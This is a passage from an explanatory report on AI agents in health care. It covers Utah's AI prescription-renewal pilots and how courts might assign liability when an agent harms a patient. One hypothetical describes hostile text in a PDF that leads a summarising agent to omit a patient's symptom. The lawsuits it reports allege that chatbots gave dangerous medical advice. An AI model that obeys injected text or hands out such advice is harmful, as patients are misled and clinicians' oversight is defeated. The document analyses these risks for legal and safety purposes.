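The 22 renewals that neither physician supported matter most for safety, because in phase 2 the system would send renewals like these straight to the pharmacy. Not all such renewals would be dangerous. The state reports that Doctronic rated its early disagreements as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk.

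The 97% figure favors the system because the second physician looked only at cases the first had not approved, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer test would have both physicians review every case independently. The state's presentation to the medical board includes a more useful comparison, which found that reviewers agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. But two physicians reading the same incomplete interview may agree because neither knows about something it left out, such as the patient's ulcer.

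The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. They could tell whether the AI's decision fitted the patient's answers, but not whether those answers were true or complete. The state has since started an independent review, which could reveal more by comparing a sample of the interviews with patients' full charts and checking which patients later needed urgent care.

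About three months after launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state. If 250 patients had used the service by then, zero incidents would still be statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%. Physicians were also approving every renewal, so the absence of incidents is weak evidence of how safe the system is on its own.

The system's caution also sends work back to physicians, who were supposed to be saving time, and delays patients who could safely have had their prescriptions renewed. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might also increase the number of wrong approvals, so Doctronic should measure both rates again after any such change.

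There is less evidence of benefit. The state had anecdotal reports that patients liked the round-the-clock service and its support for several languages, but it planned to measure most benefits in later phases. Pavelle described repeat use as "off the charts", which suggests that patients find the service convenient but is not evidence that they take their medicines more reliably.

### Has Utah extended the agreement?

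Doctronic's 12-month term began at the signing, not the launch, so it ended in October 2026 after less than ten months of service. Utah law allows up to two 12-month extensions, although the original agreement mentions only one. According to the AI office's FAQ in late October, any continuation still required a decision by the office. It is unclear whether the office has since granted an extension.

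The pilot was still in phase 1 when Fierce Healthcare described it, seven months after launch. If it ended in that phase, Utah would have learned a good deal about how an AI system prepares renewals for physicians, but almost nothing about how it performs without physicians. If the state doesn't extend the waiver, normal licensing law applies again and a licensed person has to authorise each renewal.

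Nolla's agreement avoids the problem of the early start date, because its 12 months begin when the company makes its system available to customers.

### FDA's position

Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. Doctronic considers its system part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, but some experts told the Associated Press that software making these decisions needs FDA oversight. The FDA guidance described earlier partly supports the experts, because it treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device.

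FDA has not intervened. A spokesperson told the Associated Press (AP) that the agency was "committed to encouraging medical innovation" while keeping safety central. Doctronic's executives would not tell the AP whether they had sought FDA's permission. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, argues that the pending federal bill on AI prescribing, described earlier, suggests the law is at least unsettled.

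The state correctly maintains that its pilots do not interfere with FDA's authority, since FDA could still act against Doctronic at any time. But while FDA remains silent, Utah's contract is the main source of safety requirements written specifically for this system.

### The later pilots

Utah has since approved four more clinical pilots. Two of them let an AI system do more than repeat an earlier prescription.

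| Company | What the AI may do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Legion Health | Renew some psychiatric medicines | No controlled substances |
| August AI | Renew existing prescriptions | No controlled substances |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild acne and issue a first prescription | Adults only; creams and gels, no tablets |
| Expect Fitness | Assess symptoms and provide physical therapy exercises | Conservative exercises only |

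The newer pilots have stricter standards. On its page about Legion, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets thresholds of 98% and 99% for how often the system must match physicians' decisions, while Doctronic's agreement set no such threshold. If Legion's rate were measured the same way as Doctronic's, the 91% from Doctronic's first reviewers would be well below both thresholds.

Nolla's pilot is the larger step, because the system itself diagnoses the patient. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reported the company's announcement in October. The system may prescribe only low-risk skin treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must refuse or escalate cases involving children, severe acne, pregnancy or breastfeeding.

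According to the AI office's FAQ, two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. To advance, a company's system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases and never miss a condition that should have stopped it. Physicians then review prescriptions weekly after the system has issued them, and later check at least 10% a month. A severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical failure must be reported to the state within 24 hours and immediately returns the pilot to full physician review.

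Acne is a sensible condition for testing a first prescription because the harm from a wrong cream is usually skin irritation, and the patient can see whether the treatment works. Tretinoin is unsuitable during pregnancy, though, so safety depends partly on patients knowing and reporting that they are pregnant.

Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor who sits on Utah's health care AI advisory group, considers most of Doctronic's drugs low risk but warns against "scope creep". She observes in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one use of AI quickly leads to a much larger role than anyone first envisioned. In its presentation to the medical board, Utah asked for help evaluating about 40 more proposals and suggested several ways to regulate such systems permanently, including a licence for AI that would require FDA evaluation and a "digital residency"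 under state supervision.

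## Who is liable when an agent harms a patient?

Utah's agreement with Doctronic left patients free to sue over harm from the system but did not settle who would have to pay. No US court appears to have decided a malpractice case about an agent that deals with patients. Lawyers therefore rely on older rules about doctors, hospitals and defective products, and on a growing number of lawsuits over consumer chatbots, almost none of which has reached a judgment.

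| Who the patient sues | Usual claim | What she must prove |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician | Malpractice | The care was below a competent standard and caused her injury |
| The clinic | Responsibility for its staff, or its own negligence | An employee committed malpractice at work, or the clinic chose, set up or supervised the agent carelessly, and this caused her injury |
| The agent vendor or model provider | Product liability or negligence | The product was defective or lacked an adequate warning, or the company was careless, and this caused her injury |
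| Whoever made a false claim about the agent, or through it | Misrepresentation or consumer protection | The claim was false or misleading, she relied on it and she lost something as a result |

### Malpractice and the standard of care

Malpractice is negligence by a professional. To prove it, a patient normally needs an expert witness to explain what a competent clinician would have done. Courts traditionally judged competence largely by custom, so a doctor who did what most doctors did was usually not liable.

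The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved a restatement of malpractice law in May 2024. Its restatements summarise the law and recommend rules, and courts often follow them. Under this one, clinicians must show the care, skill and knowledge that similar providers regard as competent in similar circumstances. Common practice is still strong evidence of competent care, but a jury may decide that it is not good enough. The restatement is binding only in states whose courts adopt it, though some states had already moved towards this standard.

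The change matters for AI drafts because customs are forming quickly. If most clinicians come to skim drafts for ten seconds, a test based only on custom would protect them. Under the restatement, a patient could argue that skimming is incompetent even if it is common. The restatement could also help a doctor who adopts a well-tested tool before most colleagues do.

Causation may be harder to prove than carelessness. Suppose that the woman in the refill example had early heart failure, that nobody called about her ankles, and that she went to hospital eight days later. A prompt call might have had a 40% chance of preventing the admission. Courts usually require proof that better care would more likely than not have prevented the injury, so at 40% she would recover nothing. Some states compensate patients for the lost chance itself. If her losses were $200,000, she might then recover:

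$200,000 × 0.40 = $80,000

Doctors may also acquire a duty to ask patients about their use of AI, though no court has yet recognised one. In *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (*npj Digital Medicine*), Etkin and Joralemon (2026) argue that courts could come to treat failure to ask as a gap in care. They cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medications because of it. Clinicians must already ask what medications patients take, but they do not routinely ask whether a chatbot's advice has led a patient to stop a drug or consider starting one. Etkin and Joralemon suggest adding one question about chatbots at intake, which an intake agent could easily ask.

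### The clinic's own responsibility

An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, so a patient who can prove malpractice by a clinic's nurse can usually recover from the clinic. Software is not legally an employee, so a patient harmed by an agent's own mistake would more naturally claim that the clinic was careless in choosing, setting up or monitoring the agent.

Since at least 1965, when the Illinois Supreme Court decided *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, courts have recognised that hospitals owe patients duties of their own. Some states apply this doctrine only to hospitals, but a small practice can still face an ordinary negligence claim. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's alert *AI in Health Care* warns that institutions that authorise AI tools take on a duty to supervise them, and that providers who "rubber stamp" the output risk liability for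 negligence.

A staffing plan could become important evidence. Suppose a clinic gives a nurse two hours to review 240 drafts:

7,200 seconds ÷ 240 = 30 seconds per draft

A nurse would need about 42 seconds to read the average draft in the Boston simulation, before opening the chart. The patient's lawyer could then argue that the clinic had made proper review impossible. Logs of how long each draft stayed open could also help prove the patient's case.

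### Is an agent a product?

In most states, a company that sells a defective product is strictly liable for the injuries it causes, so the patient must prove that the product was defective, but not that the company was careless. One test for a defect is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Adam Raine's parents rely on this test in their suit against OpenAI over their son's suicide, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Another test is whether the risks of the design outweighed its benefits, which usually depends on whether a safer design was feasible.

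A company that provides a service is normally liable only for negligence. Most courts see hospitals as service providers, even when they use products in treatment, so a strict liability claim would usually be against the vendor.

The law is unsettled on how to classify chatbots. The main ruling came in May 2025, when a federal court in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's death. The court treated the app as a product where the alleged defect was in its design rather than in the ideas it expressed, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*.

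Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling decided. In *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Bosman, Park and Robinson say courts are becoming more willing to treat AI as a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says it is still an open question whether AI is a product, and that no court has adopted a general theory of duty or defect. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

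The line between design and ideas comes partly from a 1991 federal appeals case. Two people had relied on an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The court held that the book's contents were not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do its job might be one. If an agent tells the woman that her swelling is harmless, the vendor will probably compare that statement to the encyclopedia's contents. Her lawyer would do better to attack the design, for example the lack of a rule sending new symptoms to a nurse.

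California courts may be the next to decide whether product liability law covers chatbots. In February 2026 they consolidated twelve suits against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the group had grown to 33 suits by December 1 and that OpenAI was arguing that ChatGPT is a service. In a separate case in May, Google similarly told a court that product liability does not suit a chatbot's changing outputs, according to Mealey's' *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

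A patient's claim may be weaker against the model provider than against the agent vendor. A company that supplies a sound component is not usually liable for a dangerous product that someone else builds with it, unless the supplier was substantially involved in designing that product. The agent vendor typically chooses the agent's tools and writes its escalation rules. The model provider would be more exposed if the model itself was defective, or if the provider helped adapt it for clinics.

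### Does a warning to the doctor protect the vendor?

Drug makers have long had a defence called the learned intermediary doctrine. If the maker adequately warns the prescribing doctor about a drug's risks, it does not also have to warn the patient. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) gives three reasons for this rule. Doctors have the knowledge to weigh the risks, they deal with the patient directly, and they are best placed to give personal advice.

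Etkin and Joralemon apply the doctrine to two arrangements. When AI works behind a clinician, as a drafting tool does, the doctrine may still protect the developer. When AI advises patients directly, with no clinician in between, the reason for that protection disappears. The developer would then have a duty to warn the patient, although courts have not decided whether strict liability, negligence or some other theory should govern that duty.

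The defence concerns failure to warn, so it would not normally defeat a claim about defective design. The warning to the doctor also has to be adequate. A vendor that knew its drafts often left out questions about symptoms, but told clinics only that AI "can make mistakes", might not qualify.

The doctrine also assumes that the doctor can evaluate the risk. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) argues that the assumption fits language models badly, because a busy clinician is less able than the developer to detect fluent, invented evidence. That argument is persuasive for a made-up study or a false lab result, but less so for the swollen ankles, which the patient mentioned in the message the clinician was answering.

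### Winters v. OpenAI

The closest lawsuit to a clinic's situation is *Winters v. OpenAI*, which Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, filed in San Francisco in July 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he had chronic bowel and prostate problems and began using ChatGPT in June 2024. At first, it responded to his health questions by advising him to see a health care provider. Over the following months, he alleges, it gave him more personal advice and reminded him less often to see a provider.

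He says the chatbot diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and encouraged him to stay in a recliner and limit his movement. In July 2025 he told it about tenderness in his groin, and it replied that this was "not something dangerous". Hours later he nearly died from blood clots in both lungs. According to the complaint, his doctors thought immobility was the likely cause.

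Winters makes eight claims, including defective design, failure to warn and unlicensed practice of medicine. He argues that a small label telling users to check important information was not an adequate warning. Besides damages, he wants the court to require that conversations about medical emergencies end automatically and that ChatGPT Health be paused until independent auditors have examined it. ArentFox Schiff reports that his case has joined the coordinated California suits. No court has ruled on whether his allegations are true.

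Winters's licensing claim could matter most to clinics. Under California law, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a safety statute and the violation caused the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent, to someone the statute was meant to protect. The defendant then has to prove that it took due care. Winters relies on the state's ban on unlicensed medical practice and on AB 489, which prohibits AI from implying that it has a licence.

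The claim under AB 489 has a timing problem because the law took effect almost six months after his injury. The older ban was already in effect, but OpenAI could argue that the missing licence did not cause the clots. New York's highest court accepted a similar argument in a 1926 case about an unlicensed chiropractor, although the state's legislature later changed the rule.

Two other suits concern medication. In May the family of a college student sued OpenAI over his fatal overdose, alleging that he had followed ChatGPT's advice on mixing substances (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026). In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

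All three cases involve consumer chatbots that were not provided by a clinic, so the plaintiffs need product and licensing theories. A clinic's patient already has a professional relationship with the clinic, so she could bring a malpractice claim even if the courts decide that chatbots are services rather than products.

### False statements by the agent, and about it

A company can be liable for what its chatbot tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip, but the airline's policy page said the opposite. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the website against another, and ordered the airline to pay about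 C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision does not bind other courts and concerned a fare, but its reasoning would apply naturally to a clinic whose agent wrongly tells a patient that she doesn't need to fast before surgery. A correct instruction elsewhere on the clinic's website would probably be a weak defence.

US courts are also starting to consider false statements by chatbots. Claims Journal (2026) reported that in July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue a defamation claim against Google over statements by its Bard chatbot. The ruling did not decide whether Google is liable.

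Vendors also risk state enforcement when they exaggerate their products' accuracy. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarises hospital patients' charts for staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. Texas alleged that the company's accuracy claims were probably false and deceptive. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed that for five years it would explain how it defines and calculates such figures and disclose known risks.

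To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, a company would need to find no severe errors in about 300,000 independently checked summaries.

The settlement did not depend on proof that any patient was harmed. A patient who sued over the same advertising would have to show that it had harmed her, which would be difficult if she had never seen it. A hospital that bought the product relying on those figures might have a better claim.

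### The refill message, three ways

In the earlier hypothetical, the clinic renewed the woman's amlodipine but ignored her swollen ankles, and she was admitted to hospital with heart failure. No US court has ruled on facts like these, so the answers below are analysis rather than settled law.

In the first version, the agent drafts a reply saying that the tablets will be ready on Thursday, and a doctor approves it. This is close to ordinary malpractice, because the message on the doctor's screen mentioned the swelling, and relying on a draft does not obviously excuse the doctor any more than relying on a template would. If the clinic employs the doctor, it is normally liable too. The vendor would argue that it sold a drafting aid and that the doctor made the decision. The patient could reply that the vendor knew how often doctors miss errors, but she may not need to pursue the vendor if the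 clinic is insured.

In the second, the agent renews the drug and sends the reply on its own. There may be no careless clinician to sue, so the claim would focus on the clinic's decision to switch off review. Outside a scheme like Utah's, a renewal that no licensed person authorised would also breach prescribing rules, which could support the kind of presumption Winters wants. A California law in force since January 2026 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and blame others. The vendor is also more exposed to liability, because it cannot argue that a clinician should have passed on its warnings.

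In the third case, hostile text in the PDF makes the agent leave the swelling out of its summary, and a nurse who sees only the summary approves the refill. Whoever planted the text is liable, but the patient will probably never find them. A third party's wrongdoing does not usually excuse a defendant that should have foreseen it and taken reasonable precautions. Prompt injection is probably foreseeable by now, for the reasons given earlier.

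The patient would still have to identify a precaution that would have worked. Kearns's tests suggest that limiting the agent's access would probably not have kept the mention of swelling in the summary. A better argument is that the clinic or vendor should have shown the nurse the original message beside the summary. This change would be inexpensive and would also catch accidental errors. The nurse has a stronger defence than the doctor in the first version because the software did not show her the relevant sentence.

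### Contracts and insurance

A patient can sue anyone who may be liable, whatever the clinic and vendor have agreed. Their contract decides who bears the cost afterwards.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. Software vendors often give one for copyright claims, and clinics should check whether it extends to clinical errors. A vendor may also require the clinic to have a professional review all of the agent's output. A clinic that later stops this review would increase the risk of errors and could lose the indemnity.

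Many contracts also cap the vendor's liability, often at a year's fees. If a clinic pays $90,000 a year and a patient wins $1.2 million, a cap at that level would leave the clinic or its insurer with:

$1,200,000 − $90,000 = $1,110,000

This would be true even if the vendor's mistake caused the whole injury. A large hospital system may be able to negotiate a higher cap for injuries to patients.

Courts are less likely to enforce terms in which patients give up their claims than terms between businesses. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a hospital's requirement that patients release it from liability for negligence. A court might also have refused to enforce Doctronic's original disclaimer.

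Insurance may not cover harm caused by an agent. Malpractice policies cover professional services, and an insurer might argue that an agent's unreviewed reply was not a service by any insured professional. Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Those policies often exclude medical services already, so a clinic's malpractice policy and its vendor's cover for technology errors are the most important to check. ArentFox Schiff advises health care organisations to confirm that their policies cover AI-related product claims and to negotiate indemnities for invented facts and under-triage. A small start-up without insurance may be unable to pay such an indemnity.

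### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive defines software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software, while American courts are still debating whether software is one. EU countries must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Older agents stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial update could bring one under the new law.

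An injured patient must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove carelessness. Several provisions would help her in a case about an agent:

- If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causation that she has shown to be likely.
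- A maker remains responsible for defects that arise from its later updates, or from its failure to supply security updates.
- The maker's liability to her does not shrink because a third party also contributed to the harm.
- A contract cannot exclude or limit the maker's liability to her.

The rule on third parties covers an attacker who exploits a weakness, so it would matter in the third refill scenario. It would also stop a vendor from using a doctor's approval of the draft to reduce its liability to the patient, though the vendor could seek a contribution from the clinic under national law.

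The definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A hospital that builds its own agent, as Epic's Agent Factory will allow, might therefore face strict liability as its manufacturer.

It is uncertain whether EU product liability law covers an agent's wrong advice, an issue similar to the one in the American mushroom case. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The new directive still does not count information as a product. Courts will probably treat an agent's wrong advice differently, because it comes from software that failed to work safely, but no court has yet had to decide.

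The directive does not cover claims that a clinician was negligent, which national law still governs. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on fault-based liability for AI. *Beyond Automation* (2026) cautions that the practical effect of the product rules will also depend on how each country implements them.

### Do clinicians take the blame for errors they cannot catch?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A clinician who approves AI drafts fits this description. Experiments suggest that physicians miss most planted errors, and their employer usually decides how many drafts they review. The clinicians in the Dutch study could not see the instructions that shaped the drafts. If the learned intermediary doctrine also protects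 the vendor, clinicians could carry most of the legal risk despite having the least control over the software.

Juries may be more lenient than this argument assumes. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, a 2021 experiment with 2,000 US adults, found that participants judged physicians who accepted an AI's advice less liable than those who rejected it. The participants were not deciding real lawsuits, and the cases concerned treatment choices in precision medicine, not patient messages. The finding is slightly worrying because it gives physicians a legal reason to agree with the AI.

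There is a good case for keeping clinicians responsible. The law requires reasonable care, not perfect detection, and doctors should read the messages they answer. If approval carried no legal risk, clinics would have less reason to give staff time to review messages, and human review could become a formality that mainly exempts them from California's AI label. Injured patients would also lose their most dependable source of compensation while courts spend years deciding whether software is a product.

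But holding someone responsible improves care only if that person can do something about the error. A clinician should answer for a problem that a careful clinician would have noticed with the original message, the relevant chart and enough time, as with the ankles in the first version of the refill example. If the clinic allowed 30 seconds per draft, most of the blame belongs to the clinic. If the software hid the symptom or invented a convincing test result, the vendor is mainly to blame.

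Existing law can reach roughly this result, because courts assess professional negligence, institutional negligence and product defects separately, and many can divide damages between defendants. The claim against the vendor is the weak point. Until courts accept it, or clinics negotiate indemnities that cover it, clinicians and their insurers will probably pay for some errors that only the vendor could have prevented.
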